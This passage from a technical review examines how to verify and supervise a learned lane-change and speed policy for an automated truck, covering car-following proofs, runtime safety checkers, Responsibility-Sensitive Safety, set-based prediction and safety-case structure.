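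To restore the argument, the car-following rule must already hold for the new leader when the truck starts the lane change. At equal speeds of 22 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 29 m if the controller can brake throughout the manoeuvre. If the truck's speed stays fixed for the whole 4 s and the brakes need another 0.5 s, the required gap is 117 m. The cost study doesn't make clear whether the IDM runs during a lane change, which changes the required gap by almost 90 m.

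The truck must also keep a safe distance from its old leader until it has left the old lane, about 3.6 s after the command. Loos and colleagues model this by letting a car occupy two lanes at once and requiring its controller to obey the rule in both. Their model also helps define a safe abort. While the truck occupies both lanes, the vehicles behind it in the old lane must still keep their distance, so it can move back. Once it has left the old lane, returning is a new lane change that needs its own check. On a real road, however, a driver behind may start closing the gap before the truck has left the lane.

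For the vehicle behind in the target lane, the truck becomes the leader. The precondition has the same form:

s_r + v²/2B_t − v_r²/2b_r > (1 + A_r/b_r)(v_rτ + A_rτ²/2)

Here s_r is the space between the trailer and the follower, B_t is the truck's hardest braking, and v_r, b_r and A_r are the follower's speed, guaranteed braking and maximum acceleration. τ runs from the lane-change command until the follower brakes. Suppose both vehicles brake at 6 m/s² and the follower can accelerate at 1.5 m/s². The truck reaches the line after 0.4 s and the follower's driver brakes 1 s later, so τ is 1.4 s. The table compares the result with the worked example of the gap filter for a truck at 22 m/s.

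| Speed of the car behind | Space that the gap filter requires | Space that the contract requires |
|---|---|---|
| 27 m/s | 76.4 m | 69.5 m |
| 22 m/s | 7.5 m | 40.3 m |
| 19 m/s | None | 24.8 m |

The two rules require roughly the same gap for the fast car, but the contract requires larger gaps for the slower ones. It has to allow for a driver who is speeding up just as the truck pulls out and brakes, while the filter assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed. At 22 m/s, the contract requires 29 m ahead of the truck and 40 m behind it. With the truck's own 16.5 m, that makes 86 m of free lane, which is rare on busy motorways.

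Loos and colleagues use the same two-sided condition for a car that enters a lane, but they leave out the reserve for reaction time because every car in their model makes a new control decision the instant another car appears. Human drivers take time to react, so a truck in ordinary traffic needs the stricter condition, which includes the reserve.

Even this version relies on the driver behind to brake. Prebet and colleagues prove a mirror-image rule in which the car in front protects itself by accelerating away. Their proof assumes that both cars have the same top speed, so the car in front can eventually match the speed of the one behind. Some cars in the cost study drive 10 m/s faster than the truck's limit, so the truck cannot escape them by accelerating, however long the gap.

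### Hybrid-system proofs

Loos and colleagues wrote their model as a hybrid program, which combines control decisions with differential equations for the motion between them. The lead vehicle may accelerate or brake at any rate within its limits, at any time, so one proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera covers every possible braking pattern, whereas a simulation samples only some of them.

The proof has four stages. The first covers two cars in one lane. The second covers any number of cars in one lane and shows that each is safe with respect to all the cars ahead, so reaction delays do not add up along a queue. The third allows cars to appear in the lane and disappear from it, and the fourth joins several such lanes into a motorway. Only the first stage depends on the details of the speed controller, so engineers who replace the controller need to redo only the two-car proof.

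Loos and colleagues proved that cars never collide on a straight motorway, however many lanes and vehicles it has. The proof assumes that every car obeys the rule, that sensors are exact and that a chosen acceleration takes effect immediately, although the update time can absorb some delay. They left curved lanes and sensor errors to future work.

This kind of proof works for a learned tactical policy because it does not depend on how the policy makes decisions. A network of any size may choose the set-points and request lane changes, as long as the controller applies the braking rule and something rejects lane changes that fail the precondition. The proof does not show that the truck will make progress. If a policy requested only lane changes that fail the precondition, the truck would be safe but would never overtake.

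### Proving something about the network itself

Prebet and colleagues asked whether a trained network obeys such a rule without anything to correct it. Their car drives in a single lane and chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. They first proved a following rule similar to the one above, in which reaction time and brake force may vary during the drive. A second program then searched for every traffic state in which the rule forbids the network's choice. If it had found none, the network would have been safe for drives of any length.

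The first network failed. In 3.6 hours, the search found 14,917 regions of unsafe states. The researchers started simulations from one example in each region, which produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. They attribute the failure partly to the simulator, where the other cars are driven by the IDM and seldom brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn from emergency stops.

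For the second network, they made cars start emergency stops at random, with a 15 per cent chance in each control cycle. The network then completed 1,000 test drives behind braking cars without a crash. The search still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and examples from them led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars. The two results are compatible because random tests mostly start from common situations, while the search looks for the worst ones. But completing 1,000 drives without a crash, twice as many drives as in the main test of the two-layer truck, did not mean that the network had learned the rule.

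The search also exposed errors in the simulator. In 221 simulated cases, the car crashed even though it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, and they disappeared with finer steps. A similar error could affect the truck studies. If a program updates a truck's position every 0.1 s, the stopping distance from 25 m/s can be wrong by 1.25 m in either direction, depending on whether the program uses the speed at the start or the end of each step.

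This method does not yet scale to the Chalmers policy. The researchers limited the second network to two layers of 16 units because the effort grows exponentially with network size. The policy in the multi-objective study has three layers of 256 units and also handles lane changes.

### Building the controller from its specification

Nilsson and colleagues computed a cruise controller to meet a set of written requirements, rather than designing one and then proving it safe. They took the requirements from an international standard for adaptive cruise control and expressed them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating that a condition must hold always or eventually. Under these requirements, the time gap must always stay above a minimum and, for comfort, braking must never exceed 0.3 g. If the car remains in gap-keeping mode, it must eventually reach the desired gap and stay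 there.

The computation begins with all states that satisfy the safety requirement. It removes every state from which some behaviour of the leader would force the car out of the set at the next step, whatever the controller did. Because this shrinks the set, it repeats the test until there are no more states to remove. From each remaining state, at least one control action keeps the car inside the set. The researchers computed the set in two ways, first with continuous regions bounded by flat surfaces and then with a finite grid of states. They tested the controllers in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, and on radio-controlled cars.

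Nilsson and colleagues guarantee safety after a cut-in only if the new situation lies inside the final set, because no controller can prevent a collision if a slow car cuts in directly ahead. When the truck itself changes lanes, the gap and the leader's speed also jump to new values, so the precondition for the lane change is that those values lie in the set.

The comfort limit on braking makes the set small for emergencies. With braking of 0.3 g and the other dry-road assumptions, the vehicle-following rule requires a gap of about 80 m at 25 m/s, or 3.2 s. At shorter gaps, a separate emergency controller has to take over, and the computed set gives the exact point at which it must do so.

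A learned tactical layer would keep only part of this guarantee. The minimum time gap does not depend on the desired speed or gap, so it holds however often the policy changes them. The guarantee of reaching the desired gap applies only if the car stays in one mode indefinitely. If a policy sends a new set-point every second, the controller may never settle. The method also uses only three quantities (the car's speed, the leader's speed and the gap) and assumes that the leader does not change within radar range. Adding the vehicles in the next lane would greatly increase the computation.

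### Speed and steering in one vehicle

Speed and steering affect each other, so a truck also needs a contract between its two low-level controllers. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, wrote one for a mid-size car:

- The steering controller keeps the car's sideways position, sideways speed, heading error and turning rate within fixed limits, provided that its forward speed stays in an agreed range and the road does not bend too sharply.
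- The speed controller keeps the forward speed in that range, provided that the product of sideways speed and turning rate stays below a limit.

The two guarantees can rely on each other without making the argument circular. If both hold at the start, neither can be the first to fail, because each holds for as long as the other does.

To enforce the limits, Xu and colleagues use control barrier functions. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller must ensure that

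dh/dt ≥ −γh

for some positive constant γ. The car may approach the edge, but ever more slowly, so it never crosses. A small optimisation then picks the permitted command closest to the one that an ordinary controller would have given. The ordinary controller can be a black box, which means that a learned one could take its place.

The contract does not cover lane changes, because it guarantees that the car stays in its lane. It also excludes stopping, because its speed range has a lower limit above zero. It does not cover a trailer either, because the steering model has four variables and a tractor and semitrailer need at least two more, the angle between the units and its rate of change. The researchers search for h among polynomials, and a fourth-degree polynomial has up to 70 coefficients in four variables but up to 210 in six.

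The vehicle-following proofs are not designed for trailers either. Loos and colleagues treat vehicles as points, and Prebet and colleagues give both cars the same length. Accounting for the truck's 16.5 m length is simple on a straight road, but the trailer's swing and the risk of rollover would require a different model of motion.

### Bounding the difference between plan and motion

A lane change fits into a contract more easily if the controller guarantees to stay close to a planned path instead of the centre of a lane. FaSTrack, a method that Herbert, Chen and colleagues published in 2017, calculates how close the vehicle can be guaranteed to stay. It treats planning and tracking as a game in which the planner, using a simple model of motion, tries to get as far as possible from the vehicle, which follows a more realistic model. The largest separation the planner can force is the error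 bound. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by this distance, so the real vehicle stays clear of the obstacles on any plan that avoids the enlarged versions. The 2017 demonstration used a simulated quadrotor.

In a simplified calculation, if the real truck can accelerate sideways at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 1 s to reach the 0.8 m/s at which SUMO's lane change starts, and by then it is 40 cm behind the plan. That is more than the 32.5 cm between the truck's side and the lane marking. If the plan reversed direction halfway across, as Hoel's agent did, a truck that had caught up with the plan would overshoot it by 1.6 m, half the width of the lane.

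The error bound holds for any planner that follows the simple model, including a neural-network tactical policy of any size. But the bound has to cover the worst sequence of commands, so it shrinks if the interface forbids reversals or requires a smooth path. The game also becomes computationally demanding to solve as the vehicle model gains variables, which is again an obstacle for a truck with a trailer.

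### Checking the lane-change logic

Some interface faults depend on the order of events more than on distances or speeds. For example, a second command may arrive before the truck has finished the first. Model checking suits these faults because it explores every state that a finite model can reach and, if one breaks a requirement, returns the steps that led there.

For Hoel's agent, a model would need only the target lane, the truck's progress towards it and the next command. A suitable requirement is that every lane change ends in the centre of a lane within 5 s. If the policy may send any command each second and a change takes 2 s or more, the model checker would quickly return the sequence left, right, left, right as a counterexample. Engineers could have found the fault this way before training the agent.

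*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) combines this approach with proofs about motion. It takes a model of a leader and a follower from KeYmaera and implements a separate program that makes the cruise-control decisions. A hybrid program could also contain complicated decisions, but the paper describes its language as too low-level to express them conveniently.

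Supervisory control theory uses a model of possible events and a list of forbidden states to compute which commands to disable, and it disables no more than necessary. In 2017, Zita, Mohajerani and Fabian applied formal verification to the lane-change module of an autonomous car. In 2019, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian compared supervisory control theory, model checking and deductive proof on decision software for an autonomous vehicle in development. They concluded that engineers need several methods, since each suits different kinds of requirement.

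All of these analyses depend on a model that matches the real program, and they reduce distances to simple conditions such as "gap safe" or "gap unsafe". They can include a learned policy by assuming it may send any command at any time. The resulting proof is about the interface, so it stays valid when the researchers retrain the policy.

### Following a network's behaviour step by step

Reachability analysis includes the network in the calculation. It starts with a range of speeds and positions and computes a set that contains every state the car could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, every drive from the starting range is safe for the number of steps computed. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess tends to grow with each step.

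The ARCH competition, in which research groups compare verification tools, includes an adaptive cruise control task of this kind. A small neural network controls a car at about 30 m/s, roughly 80 to 100 m behind a leader that starts to brake at 2 m/s². The tools must prove that the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 s, over a period of 5 s, and several have done so. The task is a weak test of safety, though, because a car that held its speed would also pass. The gap would shrink by only about 12 m, staying above the limit of about 52 m. Prebet and colleagues contrast such results with their own proof, which has no time limit.

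A tactical policy is harder to analyse in this way than a speed controller, because a small change in traffic can switch its choice from one command to another, and the analysis must then cover both. With eight commands and one decision a second, there could be up to 32,768 command sequences to cover after 5 s, which is slightly longer than a lane change takes.

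## Checking the learned layer's commands while the truck drives

A safety proof made before deployment covers a learned policy only if something on the truck rejects commands that break the proof's conditions. A checker, a program simple enough for engineers to verify, does this by inspecting each command while the truck drives. If the checker rejects all of the policy's options, the truck performs a fallback action, a fixed cautious response such as braking in its lane.

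### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. It began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe industrial plants that kept outdated control programs because a faulty replacement could halt production. Taking a majority vote among three copies of a controller didn't solve the problem, because two old copies would always outvote a single upgraded one, and upgrading two copies would let a bug through. The researchers instead ran new software under a trusted safety unit that handled all its communication with the outside. In a demonstration, they invited the audience to insert bugs into a program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and report that no change could make the control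 worse.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a fast sorting program that cannot be verified and a slow one that has been verified. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from altering any item, and checks that the output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

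Driving is harder to check, because there is no quick test of whether overtaking now is the correct decision. Sha proposes a weaker check, which is whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that the command leads to. In the Boeing 777, for example, the complex flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, derived from the older 747, can handle.

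*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all safety limits, and as recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The checker has to act while the state is still recoverable, so it shrinks the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one time step.

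The vehicle-following rule proved by Loos and colleagues has this form. Suppose the truck and its leader are travelling at 25 m/s, with the dry-road braking rates used earlier. A 20 m gap is admissible but not recoverable, because the truck would hit the leader if the leader made an emergency stop. A 30 m gap is recoverable, but the truck could use up the remaining margin before the next check, so it must brake now. Above about 36 m, the truck can follow the policy's set-points.

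In this design, engineers need to verify only the backup controller, the monitor and the switch. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the main controller may be a neural network or even a human pilot. The tutorial's example is Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Braking a truck can be riskier than pulling up an aircraft, because a car may be close behind the truck, while the sky above an aircraft is usually empty.

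The original Simplex also never returns control to the main controller once the backup has taken over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. On a motorway, this could leave a truck standing in a live lane. Their version returns control to the network when it is safe and retrains the network after it has proposed something unsafe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to prove the backup safe in advance by checking its output at runtime as well. A truck could then use model predictive control as its backup, even though such controllers are hard to verify beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same basic pattern for controllers that combine neural networks with symbolic planning.

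### Masking, replacement and projection

A checker can intervene at different points. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose and then swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. Projection changes an unsafe action as little as possible:

a_safe = the safe action a that minimises |a − a_policy|

Suppose a policy requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² when anything above −0.5 m/s² is unsafe. Projection changes the request to −0.5 m/s², while replacing it with a fixed fallback might give −4 m/s². Masking would have limited the policy's choice to −0.5 m/s² or less from the start.

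Masking suits the Chalmers truck because the policy has only eight commands and the checker can test them all every second. Masking a continuous range of accelerations would require computing the whole safe range before each decision, whereas replacement requires testing only the chosen action. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for accelerations. But "change left" is not clearly nearer to "stay in lane" than to "slow down". Projection therefore fits the low-level controller better than the tactical layer, and the barrier functions of Xu and colleagues already work that way.

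The interventions also affect learning differently. Masking prevents the agent from ever trying the blocked actions. With replacement, the training program must credit the outcome to either the action the policy proposed or the one the truck carried out. Crediting the proposed action can make a dangerous lane change look harmless, because the truck braked instead each time the policy proposed one. Crediting the executed action keeps the record accurate. A Deep Q-Network can learn from such records, but PPO is designed for training data that comes from the policy's own choices.

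In experiments on a simulated inverted pendulum, only agents with provably safe forms of these interventions were guaranteed to stay safe. This result is of little help in choosing an intervention for traffic, because the pendulum's equations are known and the task involves no other road users.

The truck studies mostly use masking. Pathare and colleagues use a gap filter, and *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* removes a lane change from the available actions if the truck or its new follower would have to brake harder than a set limit to avoid a collision. The paper concludes that the truck never causes a collision, since the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that controls its speed is also crash-free. This conclusion depends on the IDM's assumptions about braking.

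### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Any of these interventions needs a definition of "safe". The best known for road traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observe that no vehicle can be guaranteed never to be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS is therefore meant to guarantee that the vehicle never causes an accident, while allowing for reasonable mistakes by others. Its rules are an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, and if every driver followed them, there would be no accidents.

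For two vehicles in one lane, the minimum distance, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives it, is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles. In the worst case, the rear vehicle accelerates at a_max throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min, while the front vehicle brakes at b_max from the start.

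This is the same condition that Loos and colleagues proved for car-following. Expanding the squared term gives

d_min = (1 + a_max/b_min)(v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ²) + v_r²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

which is their braking rule with the update time renamed as the response time. The mathematical guarantee is therefore no stronger. RSS adds an account of who is responsible when someone breaks a rule.

The required gap depends heavily on how hard the leader might brake. With the dry-road figures used earlier, a truck at 25 m/s needs 36 m if it assumes the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s², and 13 m if it assumes at most 5 m/s². If the leader hits something and stops instantly, the truck needs 75 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want manufacturers and regulators to agree on such values, because assuming harder braking protects against rarer events but leaves gaps that other drivers will fill.

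*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) pairs each safe distance with a "proper response", which the vehicle must carry out when the distance becomes too short. According to the paper, these responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use. In the single-lane rule, the vehicle behind is responsible for keeping a safe gap. A check based on this rule therefore makes the truck keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but relies on the driver behind to keep a safe distance from the truck.

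### Checking against every legal movement

Set-based prediction considers the whole traffic scene, whereas RSS compares vehicles in pairs. A program computes every position that each surrounding vehicle could reach, and the checker accepts a manoeuvre only if the truck stays clear of all those positions. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which starts with all the space a car could physically occupy and removes the parts it could reach only by breaking traffic rules. The paper's own method also removes positions from which the car could no longer avoid breaking a rule. The smaller region still includes every legal movement, and the truck is more likely to find a safe path around it.

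Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². After 1 s, its possible positions cover 5.5 m of road, plus the car's own length. After 2 s they cover 22 m, and after 4 s, the duration of the truck's lane change, they cover 88 m. A speed limit of 36 m/s only reduces the 88 m to 82 m. Most of the range comes from the car possibly braking, which is legal if its driver has a reason.

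Because the regions grow so quickly, no checker could verify a whole journey this way. The method in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) verifies only a short way ahead. The vehicle starts with a fail-safe plan, a trajectory to a safe state that the checker has already verified. It adopts a new plan only if that plan also includes a verified fail-safe continuation. If no new plan passes, the vehicle carries out the old fail-safe plan, so it always has a safe option. In the planner in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory, which a verifier checks against the worst-case movements of the surrounding traffic.

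A gentler fail-safe plan makes the vehicle more cautious, because the checker has to predict further ahead and is more likely to reject an ordinary manoeuvre. Stopping from 25 m/s takes 6.25 s at 4 m/s², by which time the car in the example could be anywhere along about 160 m of road. A truck that can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet surface needs 8.3 s, and that stretch grows to about 240 m. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

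*SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to a language model that makes a car's driving decisions. It uses other vehicles' most likely movements to account for interaction and their full sets of possible movements to ensure safety. The guarantee covers all behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules and motion models, and a fail-safe solution is always available. A similar checker could supervise a learned truck policy.

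Both RSS and set-based prediction rely on other drivers to follow some rules. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that if a vehicle's plans are safe against traffic that obeys the law, its maker can argue that it is not liable for a crash. It also notes that the calculated safe region depends on assumptions about how aggressively others drive. The main difference between the two methods is that RSS needs only a few agreed braking and reaction values, while set-based prediction also needs machine-readable traffic rules, a map and enough computing time to repeat the calculation for every nearby vehicle.

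### Ten networks that may disagree

In their 2020 highway study, Hoel and colleagues checked something else, the agent's familiarity with the situation. They trained ten networks to estimate the value of each action, and each estimate was a sum of two parts:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + βp_k(s, a)

Training adjusts f_k, while p_k is a fixed random network. The factor β was 50. Each experience entered each network's memory with probability one half, so the ten networks learned from different data. Each f_k learns to compensate for its own p_k in familiar situations, so the ten estimates agree there. The estimates scatter in unfamiliar situations because f_k has not learned to compensate for p_k.

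The researchers measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, c_v, which is the standard deviation of the ten values divided by their mean. The truck takes the action with the highest mean value among those with c_v below 0.02. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s². The researchers chose the threshold after observing that c_v settled at around 0.01 in test drives after four million training steps.

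On traffic like that in training, the ten networks together scored slightly higher than a single Deep Q-Network (DQN) and varied less between training runs. The researchers switched off the threshold for these tests, so the study does not show how often the truck would brake unnecessarily. If false alarms triggered the fallback once in 1,000 decisions, a truck that decided once a second would brake hard about 32 times in a nine-hour day.

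The threshold was active in the tests outside the training distribution. Oncoming vehicles, which were absent from the agent's training, pushed c_v above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In the test where the standard DQN hit a stationary vehicle, the ten networks also gave their highest value to keeping the truck's speed while the vehicle was far away. When the vehicle came within the 200 m sensor range, c_v rose above the threshold and the fallback stopped the truck in time. Braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s takes 78 m, so there was ample room.

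With the car approaching from behind at 55 m/s, the ten networks again ranked a dangerous lane change highest. The lane change had a c_v above 0.025, so the threshold blocked it. Staying in lane and slowing gently had a c_v of about 0.015, so the truck did that until the car had passed. The margin was narrow, because a threshold of 0.03 might have let the truck pull out.

The right threshold also depends on the reward. With at most 1 point a second and a discount factor of 0.99, action values can reach 100, where a threshold of 0.02 corresponds to a disagreement of 2 points. Subtracting half a point from every second's reward would hardly change which actions were best, but it would halve a mean of 100 and double c_v. With the cost study's reward in euros, action values can be close to zero or negative, which makes c_v meaningless. Using this check on the two-layer truck would therefore require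 a different measure of disagreement. It would also require a set of value networks, because PPO does not estimate action values.

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) tested the method on a car with two layers. Four times a second, the policy decided whether to go, give way or follow a particular vehicle, and the IDM carried out the decision. A threshold of 0.2 eliminated all collisions in the 100 test drives that resembled training. In one of those collisions, disagreement had risen well before the crash, while the agent was failing to brake. The threshold also prevented most of the collisions that occurred when other vehicles drove at up to 20 m/s, compared with 8 to 12 m/s in training. A larger share of drives used the fallback as speed increased.

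The fallback in that study could brake at 10 m/s², twice what a loaded truck might manage on a dry road. From 10 m/s, the car stops in 5 m and the truck in 10 m. At an intersection, the extra 5 m can put the cab in the path of crossing traffic, so the result doesn't apply to trucks without a lower maximum deceleration and an earlier warning.

### Is hard braking a safe fallback?

Braking in lane is a sensible response to an obstacle ahead, but it shifts the risk to drivers behind. The table gives the gap a following driver needs if both vehicles are moving at 25 m/s and the truck brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s². The reaction times and braking rates are assumptions.

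| Vehicle behind | Reaction time | Braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, attentive driver | 1 s | 8 m/s² | 4 m |
| Car, distracted driver | 2 s | 8 m/s² | 16 m |
| Loaded truck | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| Loaded truck with hot brakes | 1 s | 2.5 m/s² | 72 m |

Most drivers could cope with the braking, but a truck with hot brakes could not stop in time at any normal following distance. Hoel and colleagues don't report rear-end risk from the fallback, and their simulation would miss much of it because SUMO's standard drivers choose speeds at which they can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. The reward penalised the agent for making another vehicle brake harder than 4.5 m/s², but the fallback, which overrides the agent after training, is not subject to any such rule.

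The truck may not be able to brake that hard. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², it would take 104 m to stop instead of 78 m. On ice, or partway through a lane change, the wheels may lock and the trailer may swing out. Braking on a false alarm also costs money. One second at 4 m/s² slows a 40-tonne truck from 25 to 21 m/s, and getting back to 25 m/s uses about 0.51 euros of electricity, which is more than the profit on the cost study's ideal trip.

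The two-layer truck has a gentler option, because its IDM keeps a gap even when the policy is uncertain. If the stationary vehicle appeared 200 m ahead, the IDM with Hoel's 2018 settings and a 1 s time gap would start braking at about 1.7 m/s². When uncertainty is high, the checker could therefore refuse lane changes and gradually lengthen the time gap, reserving hard braking for cases where the IDM requires it. The Chalmers group has not tested this combination.

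### A shield tested in staged emergencies

In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) trained a car's policy with a safety filter they call a shield. The policy chooses a lane manoeuvre and one of four speed manoeuvres (accelerate, maintain, brake or brake hard), and conventional software carries them out. The shield stops an action when it detects a high risk of a collision or leaving the road.

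Most of the test scenarios were emergencies of three kinds, modelled on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping. In the first, the car ahead brakes; in the second, a car cuts in and then brakes; and in the third, the car ahead swerves away to reveal another that is braking. A fourth set of scenarios used recorded German motorway traffic. The table gives the share of tests in which the controlled car reached its goal.

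| Policy | Recorded traffic | Braking leader | Cut-in | Hidden vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choices | 64% | 53% | 46% | 24.5% |
| Trained on recorded traffic | 88% | 52% | 61.5% | 16% |
| Trained on emergencies | 70% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 54% |
| Trained on both, with easy cases added | 82% | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75% |

Even the best all-round policy failed in 30.5 per cent of cut-ins. A failure could be a collision, a standstill, a time-out or leaving the road, and the results for each policy do not separate them. The random policy's results show roughly how well the other software performs without learning. With that policy, the car failed to reach its goal in about half of the braking-leader and cut-in tests, despite the manoeuvre controller and, if it was active in those tests, the shield.

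The experiment does not isolate the shield's contribution. To test the value of the hierarchy, Abdelhamid and colleagues trained an agent that controlled steering and acceleration directly, which also meant removing the part of the shield that protects against sideways errors. Either change could explain why that agent drove off the road in nearly every drive and never reached its goal. The descriptions of the staged emergencies also mention no vehicle behind the car, so hard braking carried little risk, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths without reacting to the car.

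The study cites a stronger result for SafetyNet, a planner trained on human driving that switches to a fallback trajectory when it predicts a collision. The fallback cut collisions by 95 per cent compared with the learned planner alone. This comparison isolates the fallback's effect, which the truck studies have not yet done.

### Reliance, shared errors and broken assumptions

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to drive safely without it. In an extreme case, *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* left collision penalties out of the reward because the filter handled safety. The reward included only terms for speed, lane changes and reaching an exit. This is harmless while the filter works, but it undermines any claim that the policy and the filter are independent protections.

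Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous lane change once every 100 km and the filter misses one in 1,000. If the two kinds of error are independent, the truck makes a dangerous lane change once every 100,000 km. If training behind the filter leads the policy to propose one every kilometre, the truck makes one every 1,000 km. Engineers can counter this by penalising the policy for each rejected proposal, or by retraining it on those proposals, as Phan and colleagues do. They should also count the rejections, since a rising number would show that the policy is getting worse before it causes a crash.

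The policy and the filter are also not independent if they use the same sensor data. If the sensors miss a car in the next lane, both layers treat the lane as empty. Using ten networks doesn't help, because an empty lane is a familiar input and their outputs will agree. Smaller errors reduce the safety margin without warning. At 25 m/s, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 m/s shortens the RSS distance by about 3 m. In Albeaik and colleagues' road test, the radar briefly locked on to a vehicle farther ahead, an error that can hide the danger completely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. On the truck, this could mean giving the filter its own sensor.

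Finally, a filter's guarantee no longer holds when traffic violates its assumptions. If the car doing 55 m/s is 100 m behind the trailer when the truck, travelling at 25 m/s, starts to change lanes, a model that caps every car's speed at 36 m/s would predict a 56 m gap after the four-second manoeuvre. The car would actually reach the trailer in 3.3 s. The checker can avoid this error by removing the cap for any vehicle already exceeding it, but the predicted regions then grow whenever someone speeds, and the truck has to wait longer to overtake.

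## Building a safety case for a layered truck

A checker that rejects dangerous commands protects the truck only while its assumptions hold. The manufacturer has to show that they do, usually with a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the components of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim might be that the truck does not hit the vehicle ahead. The evidence could be a proof, a brake test or a record of road trials, and the argument is the reasoning that connects that evidence to the claim.

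The top claim is normally that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nobody can test that directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. This also exposes assumptions. For example, the car-following proof assumes that the sensors measure the gap correctly, which becomes a claim about perception in the safety case. Engineers also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for the Chalmers truck is that its cruise control may not run during a lane change.

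### Five claims about one truck

Suppose the top claim is that a two-layer truck with a semitrailer can safely drive itself on dry three-lane motorways at up to 25 m/s. A short safety case could divide that claim as follows.

| Part | Claim | Evidence needed | What the published truck studies supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Whatever the policy commands, the truck can stop behind its leader | A proof that includes brake limits and delay, and brake tests at different loads and temperatures | Simulations with the IDM, but no brake tests |
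| Learned policy | It rarely requests a dangerous manoeuvre, and it makes progress | Rates for each type of failure in representative traffic, and a search for the worst cases | 8 failures in 500 drives, not separated by type |
| Interface | Every command has a defined effect, expires when outdated and can be aborted safely | A contract, model checking, and tests with late, lost and repeated commands | A list of eight commands, with no expiry or abort |
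| Perception | Errors in position, speed and lane stay within the limits that the other claims assume | Sensor readings from real roads, compared with accurate reference positions | Exact values from SUMO, with random errors in some of Hamze and colleagues' tests |
| Whole vehicle | The remaining risk is acceptable on the stated roads | Track tests, road trials and monitoring after launch | Simulated drives only |

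The researchers aimed to compare learning methods rather than certify a truck, so the gaps in the last column are expected. Pathare's thesis acknowledges that most machine-learning methods lack formal safety guarantees and can be hard to interpret, which makes them harder to validate for real traffic.

Supporting each of the five claims separately would not establish the top claim, because their failures may be connected. Suppose that the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop once every 50,000 km, and that the truck's brakes fall short of the assumed deceleration 1 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide once every 5 million km. But if the brakes fall short whenever it rains, and a fifth of emergency stops happen in rain, they coincide once every 250,000 km. Restricting the truck to dry roads removes this problem only if the truck can detect rain and has somewhere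 safe to stop.

### Reusing the brakes and stability control

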